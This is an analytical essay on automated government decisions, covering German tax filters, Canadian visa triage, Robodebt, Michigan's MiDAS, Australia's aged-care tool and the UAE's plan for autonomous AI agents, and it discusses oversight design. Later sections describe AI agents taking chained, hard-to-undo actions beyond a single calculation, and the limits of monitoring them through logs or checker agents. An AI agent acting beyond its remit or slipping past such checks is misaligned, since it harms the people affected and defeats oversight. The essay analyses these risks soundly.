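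In Berlin, coverage rose from 4.35% of income tax cases in 2016 to 25.34% in 2024, according to the city finance ministry's answer to a parliamentary question (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?*, 2025). Coverage in 2024 ranged from about 20% to 33% across the city's district tax offices, although they use the same software. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the kinds of taxpayers they serve. In the German state of Thuringia, coverage in 2025 was about 38% for employees but only 12% for the group that includes businesses, farmers and landlords (Thüringer Finanzministerium, *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*).

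Higher coverage alone does not show that routing has improved. An agency can raise coverage by collecting better data, so that fewer returns look doubtful, or by making the filter less strict. The coverage figure is the same either way, but a less strict filter lets more errors through without an official seeing them.

### Routing by stakes and direction

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose that AI agents hand over to a person when an action has a large financial or operational impact, when the agent's confidence is low, or when the case is unfamiliar. They call this "human-in-the-loop", but it is hybrid in the sense used here because the agent makes most routine decisions alone. The paper doesn't test the design on real decisions.

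To account for both stakes and confidence, an agency should send a claim to an official if the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the harm an error would do, is greater than the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs €10 and an official is three percentage points less likely to be wrong than the machine. If an error would do €100 of harm, the review prevents only €3 of expected harm and is not worth doing. If a family could lose its home through a wrongful refusal, and the agency puts that harm at €10,000, the same review prevents €300 of expected harm and is worth doing. Choosing the €10,000 figure is the hard part, because it is a political judgment that somebody has to build into the routing rule.

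Cheng and Cheng also suggest that if officials repeatedly approve similar actions, the agency may be able to automate those actions. This is risky unless the agency has first planted errors to check that officials are reading what they approve.

A simpler rule lets the machine grant applications but never refuse them. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, follows this rule. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, it began using statistical models in 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China and India, and added a model for all other countries in January 2022. The models approve the eligibility part of some routine applications and sort the incoming files for officers. Routine applications include those from certain people whom Canada had approved to visit in the previous ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary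 Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The department sends the others to officers by level of complexity. None of its AI tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

Even when software approves a visitor visa applicant's eligibility, an officer still has to assess whether the applicant is admissible (a criminal record can be an obstacle) and make the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. The visitor visa as a whole is therefore human-in-the-loop, and only the eligibility step is hybrid. The electronic travel authorization, a lighter online clearance for some travellers who don't need a visa, is hybrid throughout, because software can approve both eligibility and admissibility and make the final approval decision on some applications. Software could do the same for some applicants under Canada's temporary travel programme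 for Ukrainians.

The rule is easy to apply to a visa, which an applicant either gets or doesn't, but harder to apply to housing benefit. If a tenant expects €300 a month and the machine awards €200, the decision is partly a refusal. The example agency would have to decide whether the machine can issue awards like this without an official. If it can't, officials will have to decide many ordinary claims.

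Queensland applies a similar rule to fines from roadside cameras that look for drivers using phones or not wearing seatbelts. Software checks the photographs and can clear a driver on its own, but it can't issue a fine. It passes possible offences to staff at the company that runs the cameras, who see images cropped to protect privacy. The company refers those it considers likely offences to the state revenue office, where two people review each one before deciding on a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for 2024.

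| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | – |
| Reviews by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

The first figure counts assessments rather than drivers, because the software can assess the same photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt offence. Still, nobody could look at everything, and the people in the system clearly do more than approve what the software finds. The company's staff pass on only about one in 20 of the assessments they review. About one in six of the cases that reach the revenue office doesn't lead to a fine. The auditors write that the high number of reviews allows people to check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves. It probably also keeps reviewers alert, since most of what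 they see is wrong, compared with only one proposal in 25 in the example agency's full review.

### Random checks and the power to stop a decision

Rules based on warning signs or stakes never send officials a claim that looks ordinary. Random audits address this by sending officials some claims that the machine would otherwise decide alone. If the example agency audits 2% of the 7,000 claims the machine decides each month, officials will check 140 and, if the 1% error rate is right, find one or two errors at most. The audits therefore correct very little, but they test whether the error rate really is 1%, which requires careful checks over many months.

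German law has made random checks a condition of using the tax filter since 2016. Tax offices must fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected returns and cannot limit themselves to the filter's notes. Rhineland-Palatinate originally selected 3% of returns but reduced this to 2% from the 2018 returns onward, in line with the other states.

The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz found that officials checked randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than flagged ones. Its auditors looked at 488 random-check assessments and found faults in how officials had handled 293 of them, or 60%. Officials had tried to establish the facts in only one case in five. They often skipped even easy checks on doubtful claims, such as how far a taxpayer lived from work. The tax on these assessments was more than €175,000 too low.

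The 60% includes cases in which officials hadn't clarified the facts well enough, even if the tax turned out to be right, so it isn't an error rate for the tax due. The state tax authority replied that officials had handled most of these returns before it trained them, and that results had since improved. The finding is still serious, because the German states evaluate the filter mostly with data from the random sample, and if officials miss errors in that sample, the filter looks better than it is.

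Bavaria's auditors raised similar concerns in 2022, and Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) describes the finance ministry's response. The ministry rejected special quality teams for the random cases, saying there was no evidence across the states that they helped. The auditors pointed out that only one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, had such teams, so nobody could have expected such evidence. The ministry later covered the subject in meetings and training courses, and the auditors accepted that it had largely dealt with their concerns. Training is a reasonable response, but only another check of completed files would show whether officials now examine the random cases properly.

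Officials can also stop decisions during a hold like the two-day one in the first section. At the example agency, they would see about 350 pending decisions each working day, of which three or four are wrong. If they read every file to find those, they would be doing a full review of the easy claims, which did more harm than good in the table above. The power to stop decisions is more useful against faults that affect many claims at once. If the machine normally refuses 20 claims a day and one morning marks 90 for refusal, an official can hold all of them without knowing which are wrong. This works only if somebody checks the totals before the letters go out and the official has the authority to stop a whole batch.

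### Where routing breaks

When the machine is confident but wrong, its error never reaches an official. The example agency has 70 such errors among the claims that the machine keeps, and more skilled officials would not reduce that number. The outdated register entry for the son who moved out causes an error of this kind, because nothing in the records gives the machine a reason to flag the claim. Appeals will reveal some of these errors, but a tenant who receives too much money has little reason to appeal.

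In Queensland, the confident errors are offences that the software discards, and none of the four figures in the table shows how many there are. The software discarded about 205.7 million assessments in 2024. If one in every 10,000 of these was an offence, the software missed about 20,600 offences, nearly a fifth of the number of fines. The transport department audits the system every week to check that the software's results are consistent with human assessments. To find missed offences, an audit has to include a great many discarded images, because offences among them are presumably very rare.

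The errors a filter misses also depend on what it screens for. The German filter screens for revenue losses, so it is less likely to flag a taxpayer who forgot a deduction and is paying too much.

A confidence score can also be inaccurate. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, the machine is right on 99% of the claims it scores at 99%. Suppose the law on rent limits changes and the machine is now right on only 97% of the claims it keeps, but still scores them at 99%. Wrong decisions among them rise from 70 to 210, and the agency's total rises from 310 to 450. The officials' queue does not change, so the agency cannot detect the extra errors there.

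Poor data can have the same effect on a filter with fixed warning signs. In almost 40% of the cases that Rhineland-Palatinate's auditors examined, the tax office's system hadn't correctly recorded what the taxpayer submitted. Figures were often in the wrong field, and sometimes in different fields from one year to the next. A filter that looks for large changes between years can't compare travel costs correctly if last year's are stored under something else. The auditors concluded that inaccurate data disables essential functions of the system.

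The claims left for officials are also harder than the ones they used to decide. Say officials at the example agency were wrong on 5% of claims when they handled all of them. A planner who puts 5% into the formula will expect 150 errors among the 3,000 routed claims and a total of 220. At an error rate of 8%, officials make 240 errors and the total is 310. Officials are as good at their jobs as before, but the machine now decides the easy claims that kept their average down. They may become worse over time if new staff never get simple claims to learn on. The agency therefore needs to measure officials' errors on the routed claims and compare them with the machine's errors on the same claims.

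Finally, a flag can influence the official who reads it. Even at the example agency, where routing works well, the machine's proposal is right on 89% of the routed claims. An official who sees "possible fraud" on the screen may read dishonesty into a missing bank statement that would otherwise just prompt a phone call. A flag can also narrow an official's attention to the flagged item. Something like this may have happened in Rhineland-Palatinate, where officials accustomed to working through the filter's notes gave no more scrutiny to returns that required a full examination.

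German tax offices also sort taxpayers into risk classes. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) explains that the classes draw on experience with a taxpayer's case and help determine how intensively officials check it. The classes are also meant to make full automation easier. Officials have to review a taxpayer's class when the filter issues a risk note. The classification could become circular, because a taxpayer in a low-risk class gets fewer checks, so officials find fewer problems and have less reason to change the class. Bavaria's auditors found serious defects in the risk-class model and recommended that the state suspend it until somebody had established whether it was worth the cost.

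An agency could reduce the influence of flags by wording them neutrally, for example "rent on form differs from lease" instead of "possible fraud". It could also measure that influence by adding claims the machine did not flag to the officials' queue and flagging some of them at random. If officials refuse more of the claims with the flag, the flag is causing the extra refusals. The agency would need to check every refusal again before sending it, so that no tenant lost money because of the test.

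### Is it neutral to automate only approvals?

If a rule lets the machine grant applications but not refuse them, some applicants get a quick yes and the rest get a decision by an official, as everyone did before. Whether this harms anyone depends on what happens in the officials' queue after the easy cases leave it.

Suppose 9,000 of the example agency's 10,000 monthly applicants are entitled to housing benefit. When officials decided every claim, they wrongly refused 5% of entitled applicants, or 450 a month. The agency now lets the machine approve 7,000 claims, all from entitled tenants. Officials decide the remaining 3,000, of which 2,000 are from entitled tenants, and wrongly refuse 100 of those. Wrongful refusals therefore fall from 450 to 100 a month, and no applicant is worse off. However, an entitled tenant in the officials' queue still faces a 5% risk of wrongful refusal, while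 an equally entitled tenant whom the machine approves faces none.

The calculation assumes that officials apply the same standard as before. But one in three of the claims they handle now deserves a refusal, up from one in ten, and this may make them more suspicious of every claim. If they begin to wrongly refuse 8% of entitled tenants, there will be 160 wrongful refusals, still far fewer than 450. The agency's overall figures would improve, but tenants in the officials' queue would be worse off than before the reform. The same can happen with waiting times if the agency cuts staff by more than the work has fallen.

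Who ends up in which queue also matters. Canada's example of a routine application is one from somebody it has already approved to visit. Earlier approval is a sensible sign of low risk, but first-time applicants don't have it, however strong their applications, and neither do people whose only earlier application was wrongly refused by an officer. The software never refuses anybody, but it can still prolong the effects of an old refusal because it gives the fast route to people who were approved last time.

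The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts sorting applications by complexity as automated decision-making if the machine defined the criteria. Sorting by simple legal rules that need no judgment, such as those based on the applicant's age or province, doesn't count. The government's published assessment of the visitor visa triage includes an outside review from 2018, but IRCC has since extended the models to every country.

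New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people who were refused, or who waited for months, often cannot find out whether software sorted their file. The department says that the tools speed up routine cases and help officers focus on complex ones. Even if the tools do both, first-time applicants could still be waiting longer or facing a higher risk of refusal than before.

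An agency could check whether officials refuse claims that the machine would have approved by sending them a random, unmarked share of those claims. If officials refuse some, applicants in their slower queue face a risk that those in the machine's faster queue avoid. The agency could repeat the test every year with claims of similar strength. A rising refusal rate would suggest that officials had become stricter, or that the test claims had changed in a way the agency hadn't noticed.

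## When no official acts on the case

When software can approve claims but not refuse them, an official must review every claim before it is refused. A fully autonomous system has no such check, so all 400 of the example agency's monthly errors take effect immediately, including wrongful refusals.

### What full autonomy requires

The software needs every fact that the rules mention, in a form it can read. For housing benefit, these are the tenant's rent, household and income. The income figure also has to cover the right period. If the benefit depends on what a tenant earned this month and the tax office only has her earnings for last year, the agency lacks the figure it needs. Two of the worst failures of automated government, in Australia and Michigan, involved using income figures for the wrong period.

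The rules must also determine the result once the facts are known. A formula does this, but a rule that the agency pays only a "reasonable" rent leaves room for judgment. The agency could define any rent up to 20% above the local average as reasonable, or train a model on past files to predict what an official would have decided. In both cases the designers make the judgment in advance. A tenant who pays more because she needs a flat with wheelchair access will lose out unless the designers allowed for that need.

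A legislature can also allow computers to make decisions that call for judgment. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes an Australian bill that would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations" about disability support, including decisions that involve discretion or a state of mind. Such a law would give the computer's output legal force, but it wouldn't make the software better at assessing a person's circumstances.

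The notice has to reach the person, since an appeal may now be the only way to find an error. The agency also needs someone prepared to believe the person who appeals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?*, which followed an investigation of a complaint about protection visas, urged all Australian agencies to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to check it when there is a serious question. The check has to go beyond the original data, or it will only confirm the same mistake.

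Even a perfect appeal system corrects only the errors that people appeal. Suppose half of the example agency's 400 errors give tenants too little and half give them too much. Tenants who get too much rarely complain. If one in five of the other 200 appeals, and every appeal succeeds, the agency corrects 40 errors and 360 remain. In general, let *d* be the share of errors that hurt the claimant, *a* the share of those claimants who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. If appeals introduce no new errors, the error rate after appeals is:

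*e*(1 − *das*)

With *e* = 4%, *d* = 50%, *a* = 20% and *s* = 100%, this is 3.6%. The improvement is larger than in the earlier example of full review, which removed only eight errors. Appeals come from people who have a reason to think something is wrong, so officials spend little time on correct decisions. But by the time officials review an appeal, the tenant has already gone without the money, and the people least able to write an appeal get no benefit from the system.

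### Simple entitlements and renewals

Child benefit comes close to meeting these conditions. The birth is already in a register, and the amount can depend on little more than the number of children and their ages. Parents notice if the money doesn't arrive, and the agency can pay it later. The Dutch system still needed officials for cases such as children born abroad. Norway's automated housing aid shows that a fixed formula can also handle an income-tested payment, as long as the records contain the right income.

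Renewals can be simpler still, because somebody has already established most of the facts. In Abu Dhabi, a feature of the government's TAMM platform called AutoGov automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments without the holder having to ask. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey by the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes the feature but gives no error rate for the renewals. WAM also reports that TAMM processes 95% of requests "using AI", but this could include requests that an official approved with an AI tool's help, so it doesn't measure the share decided without an official.

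A mistaken renewal usually does little damage. If the software renews the licence of a shop that has closed, an official can cancel it. A mistaken demand for money is much worse, because the recipient has to prove that the agency is wrong and may have to pay in the meantime. Australia and Michigan both used automation to demand money.

### How Robodebt created debts by averaging

Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme at Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency. It compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records gave only an annual total, so the scheme divided that total by 26.

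Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging her income over the year makes her appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

To see how this affects a debt, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rates were different.) The table compares three people who each earned A$26,000 in the year, reported no earnings during 13 fortnights on benefits, and received the full A$7,800.

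| When the person earned the money | Actual income per fortnight on benefits | Actual debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely before claiming | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| Evenly through the year | A$1,000 | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| Entirely while claiming | A$2,000 | A$7,800 | A$5,200 |

Averaging produces the same debt for all three people, which is correct only for the one with a steady income. It produces a debt for an honest person who owes nothing and understates the debt of the worst offender. Averaging also tends to overstate what people earned while claiming unemployment benefits, because they mostly claim when they have little or no work.

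An official with only the annual total couldn't have told these three people apart either. Telling them apart required a record of each fortnight's pay, which somebody would have had to get from the employer or the recipient. Checking with employers takes staff time on every case. The scheme could run cheaply because it left this work to recipients, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

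Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to pursue 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, an average of about A$3,900 each, according to a 2026 commentary by Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation. Mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

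### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that searched unemployment claims for fraud. In some cases MiDAS determined fraud and set the penalty by itself, and in others staff were involved. The agency later reviewed both groups of cases, allowing a rare comparison of two oversight structures in one organisation.

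Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft* that a claimant with a false finding against them had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had received $10,000 would therefore owe $50,000 before interest. MiDAS also looked at claims going back to 2007, and the agency sent notices to addresses that were years out of date. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they missed the deadline, the agency treated the finding as final, even when the letter had never arrived. Kohl represented some of these claimants and is critical of the agency, but the design she describes fails the condition that errors can be corrected afterwards.

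The state's first review of cases that MiDAS had decided alone found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. That figure covers only the cases reviewed, not everyone MiDAS had flagged. The agency reviewed more than 20,000 of these computer-decided cases in 2016.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had been involved. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these, upholding 7,582 and reversing 6,872 (47.5%), according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had stopped letting the computer make fraud findings in August 2015.

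Staff involvement is unlikely to have halved the error rate, because the difference is too large. If both groups had started with 93 wrong flags in every 100, staff would have had to discard about 93% of the wrong flags, and not a single correct one, to bring the error rate down to 47.5%. They would have had to go through about 210,000 flags to end up with 28,000 findings. The agency mentions nothing on this scale, and even the fairly successful staff in Allegheny County overrode only 43% of the labels that their software had applied by mistake.

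The two groups probably differed from the start, because nobody assigned cases at random and staff may have become involved when a claimant replied to the agency or when the evidence was stronger. The agency reviewed the groups in different years, possibly by different standards, and the 14,454 may not be typical of all 28,000. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a single click to a thorough investigation.

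In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged wages over a year. A claimant who earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job appeared to have earned $600 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven in which she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

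Staff involvement did not protect these claimants, presumably because averaging was the agency's normal way of establishing the facts, and officials can't be expected to catch a machine's error when their own instructions tell them to make it. Excluding the averaging cases, the agency reversed about 1,920 of the 14,454 findings, or 13%. Its announcement has no similar breakdown for the computer-only cases, so we can't tell how much of the 93% came from averaging.

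A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have worked while claiming benefits. The reversal rate therefore measures the share of findings the agency couldn't support. That is the right test for a fraud accusation, but it doesn't show how many claimants were innocent.

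Several totals for MiDAS are in circulation, and they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 53,633 | Fraud cases that MiDAS flagged, as Michigan Public reported |
| Roughly 50,000 | Cases that the agency set out to review |
| About 40,000 | People involved in those cases |
| More than 20,000 | Cases that the computer decided alone |
| Roughly 28,000 | Cases with some staff involvement |
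| More than 60,000 | Fraud findings according to Kohl |

The agency's two groups add up to its total of about 50,000. The difference from 53,633 is small enough to come from rounding or slightly different dates. Kohl's total is harder to explain. She applies the 93% to all of it, which would mean about 56,000 false findings, more than the number of cases the agency reviewed.

Kohl and Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, both write that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The agency says 40,000 is everyone it accused, rightly or wrongly. It upheld thousands of findings, so the number of people wrongly accused is almost certainly lower. By May 2017, the agency had reversed at least 25,000 findings. If it reversed the remaining staff cases at the same rate, the total would be about 32,000 reversed findings, some of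 which concerned the same person.

### When people gather the facts but can't change the result

An assessor can spend hours with an applicant and have no say in the decision. In Australia, an assessor visits an older person who wants help at home and enters information about their mobility, memory and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains that the tool turns these entries into scores and applies fixed rules to the scores. One algorithm sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue. Assessors have had to use the tool since November 2025, and they have no legal power to replace its result.

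By the definition used here, this is a fully autonomous structure, because nobody approves the classification before it takes effect. The assessors have more influence than the clerks who typed Dutch student-grant forms into the computer. They judge how well somebody can walk or wash, and afterwards they help prepare the support plan and approve some services. But SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* notes that they can do this only within the limits of the computer's result.

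There is a reasonable case for refusing assessors an override. The health department points out that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. If assessors could raise a classification, people with a sympathetic assessor might get more than others with the same needs. Moving one person forward in the queue also makes others wait longer.

On the other hand, the assessor has met the person and may have noticed something that the form doesn't cover. Extra information of this kind helped officials improve on a machine in bail and child protection. SocialMag describes a complaint about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. One complaint doesn't establish how often this happens, but an assessor would understandably want to intervene in such a case.

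Assessors also keep some discretion despite the ban on overrides. An assessor who disagrees with the likely result could describe a borderline difficulty as severe. There is no evidence on how often this happens, but an open override with written reasons would be much easier to audit.

Nobody knows how often the tool is wrong. In a report published in October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the tool's administration but did not test whether its classifications were clinically correct, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department cited 22,000 trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

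iTnews reports that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by about July 2026. If it still carries out around 200,000 assessments a year, fewer than 1% of people assessed asked for a review. The low rate is weak evidence that the assessments are accurate, since frail people may not appeal, and a review that puts the same answers through the same rules will give the same result.

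By July 2026, the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not. In October, the Ombudsman called the system's administration unreasonable and recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. In November, a Senate committee again called for a law change to allow overrides during the assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

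The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This could help people with obviously wrong results, but the system would still be fully autonomous because an official would step in only after the decision and only in unusual cases. The government has also promised to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of 2027.

### The UAE's plan for half of government

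In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI agents (language models that can operate other software) across its federal government. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government wants to move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to these agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". It will judge ministers and heads of agencies partly by how quickly they make the change.

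The same cabinet meeting approved two data policies. One makes digital records the official source of core data, and the other directs agencies to collect information once and share it. Both policies are sensible preparation for autonomous decisions, which depend on facts that software can read.

In May, the minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, announced targets of a tenfold increase in the speed of complex decisions and a 100% improvement in their accuracy and quality, as Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports. The second target is unclear. The example agency's machine is right on 96% of claims, so its accuracy can't double. The government might mean half as many errors, but it would first need to publish how many it makes now.

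The 50% target is also ambiguous, because using an agent is different from letting it decide. The first four federal agents cover procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* mostly describes them as tools that help staff work faster. By November, Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* described the target as a move to models "supported by" agentic AI. Under this wording, the government could reach 50% while officials still approved every important decision. To know how autonomous its services had become, one would need to know the coverage of each.

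Dubai's electricity and water authority illustrates the problem with counting services. WAM reports that the authority made 16 of its 21 services "AI-enhanced" and autonomous in less than 90 days. However, 13 of the 16 are supported by a single framework for reconciling payments. The automation may be useful, but it covers far fewer than 16 kinds of decision about people.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the UAE's plan reckless. They argue that an agent's mistake can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, that nobody can trace the cause once an agent has taken many linked steps, and that citizens have to prove their innocence. They also object to judging ministries by speed of adoption, which gives ministers a reason to automate a service before it is ready.

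Robodebt and MiDAS strongly support their concern about the burden of proof. Their evidence about agents is weaker, because their cases involve older kinds of software. One of them, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, isn't a clear case of full autonomy, since staff manually checked the families the algorithm flagged. Their cases also mostly concern cuts, debts and accusations of fraud, whereas many of the UAE's first services are renewals and payments.

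The government has since announced some limits. In October, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said officials had mapped all government services and found about 30% too risky for AI agents. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he called any effect on a person's livelihood a "red line" and said the institution deploying an agent is responsible for any harm.

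If the government enforces this red line strictly, it will rule out most of the situations that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh describe, such as a frozen childcare benefit or a suspended pension. But the line is hard to draw. In July, the emirate of Ajman completed what it called the country's first trade-licence renewal by an AI agent. A shopkeeper's livelihood depends on such a licence. Automatic renewal seems harmless, but an automatic refusal would cross the line, so the limit may have to apply to types of decision instead of whole services.

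There is little evidence on results so far, so it is too early to say whether the plan works. WAM's survey at the end of October lists launches and usage figures, but no error rates or successful appeals. In late November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform for agents. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that the public will get access to Mira, a government assistant, in March 2027.

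### What agents change

A fixed-rule program calculates an amount, and other software or an official then acts on it. An agent can carry out the whole process. For a housing claim, it might read the lease, match the names to the population register, write to the landlord about a discrepancy, interpret the reply, calculate the award, send the notice and start the payment.

Small errors add up over a long chain of steps. Suppose the example agency's agent takes ten steps on each claim and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the agent gets all ten right on about 90.4% of claims (0.99¹⁰). The agency would then have about 960 faulty cases a month instead of 400. To stay at 400, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.6% of the time.

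Real chains can be more or less accurate than this. An agent may notice at step six that the rent it read at step one is impossible, and go back to check. But it may also treat its own early guess as fact and fit later evidence to it. The agency therefore has to test complete cases, because good results on each separate step are fairly weak evidence of how well the whole chain works.

Agents also act on their conclusions, which makes mistakes harder to undo. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a tenant's partner has moved out. A program that only calculates benefits would produce one wrong amount, which an official could correct. An agent might also change the population register, tell the landlord and send the new household details to the tax office. If the tax office's own agent then recalculates the couple's tax, correcting the original mistake would not undo that calculation. Sharing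 data between agencies saves people from giving the same information repeatedly, but it also spreads errors from one agency to others.

An agent's task can also depend on the result of another system. Dubai's transport authority has developed an assistant that can take a driver through paying fines and then renewing the vehicle's registration in a single conversation. This is convenient when the fines are correct, but if a camera has misread a number plate, a driver whose registration is about to expire has a strong incentive to pay the fine rather than contest it.

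The UAE plans to monitor its federal agents with a "control tower", which will log every action and the reasoning behind it for continuous audit by people and other AI systems. This partly answers the objection that nobody can trace an agent's mistake. But the example agency's agent would create 100,000 log entries a month at ten steps per claim, far more than anyone could read. The log also records a wrong payment or letter only after the agent has sent it, so preventing the error requires software that can block the action first.

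Al Olama compares the planned permissions to "maker and checker" controls at banks, where one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. If an official is the checker, the step is no longer autonomous. If the checker is another agent that reads the same records, it may miss the same errors.

The person affected can sometimes check the decision instead. According to WAM's summary of the UAE's guide for designing these services, agencies should get the customer's consent before an agent acts and report what it has done. A shopkeeper who sees "renew licence for the shop on Market Street" will quickly spot a wrong address, often better than an official could. Consent is much less useful for refusing a claim or recovering a debt, because the agency can't make those decisions depend on the person's agreement.

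## Speed and capacity

Software can decide a housing claim within seconds of receiving it. An official needs minutes for the same claim and may not open it for weeks. This difference in speed is the main practical argument for taking officials out of individual decisions. However, most of the delay is time spent in a queue, which an agency can shorten without removing the official. If the software decides wrongly, the tenant must also still wait for a correct decision.

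### How a queue forms

By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, a stable backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a claim spends in the system. If the example agency receives 10,000 claims a month and each takes three months, 30,000 claims are open at any moment. If each took a week, about 2,300 would be open. The agency completes 10,000 claims a month in both cases. To cut the wait from three months to a week, it has to clear about 27,700 old claims once, which takes about 9,200 hours at 20 minutes a claim. After that, it needs only enough staff to keep up with new claims.

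A queue forms even when officials have enough time for every claim, because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. An official with nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. If one official reviews every claim, claims arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average review time, where *u* is the share of time the official is busy.

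| Share of time busy | Wait, in review times | Wait if a review takes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 33 hours |

If every review took exactly 20 minutes, these waits would halve, but they would rise just as steeply. An agency that eliminates officials' idle time as waste will therefore make the queue much longer for a small saving.

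### Staffing the example agency

Suppose each official at the example agency has 120 hours a month for reviews, after meetings, training and leave. At 20 minutes per review, each official can complete 360 a month. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would take 3,333 hours, so the agency would need 28 officials, who would be busy for 99% of their review hours.

Tenants' wait for those 28 people depends heavily on how the agency divides the work. If every official has a separate caseload, a claim waits about 42 hours of review time on average, roughly a third of an official's month. If all 28 take the next claim from a shared queue, the average wait is under an hour and a half, because each claim goes to the first official who becomes free and nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. For *N* officials sharing a queue, the average wait is *C*/(*N*(1 − *u*)) review times, where *C* is the chance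 that a new claim finds everybody busy. Separate caseloads have other advantages, such as an official who already knows the tenant.

The average also doesn't show how easily a fully occupied team falls behind. Suppose applications rise by 10% for three months, as they might in a recession. The 28 officials can review 10,080 claims a month, so the backlog grows by 920 a month and reaches 2,760. When applications return to normal, the team can review only 80 extra claims a month and needs almost three years to clear the backlog. Thirty officials could review 10,800 claims a month. Their backlog would reach 600 and disappear within a month of applications returning to normal.

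A hybrid structure needs fewer people, though the saving is smaller than the coverage suggests.

| What officials review | Claims a month | Minutes per claim | Hours a month | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 10,000 | 20 | 3,333 | 28 |
| Routed claims | 3,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 8.3, so nine |
| Routed claims, if they take longer | 3,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 17 |

Because routing sends officials the harder claims, 40 minutes per claim may be more realistic. The machine then handles 70% of the claims but reduces the staff needed by only about 40%. A small team also copes less well with uneven arrivals. Nine officials handling 3,000 claims at 20 minutes each are busy 93% of the time, as are 30 officials handling 10,000, but the average wait is about 23 minutes with nine officials and five minutes with 30. This difference hardly matters beside a tenant's total wait, but one official's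 illness will also disrupt the smaller team more.

An agency can make all these numbers look better by allowing less time per claim. At 25 claims an hour, four officials could approve everything the machine proposes, but hasty review catches fewer errors.

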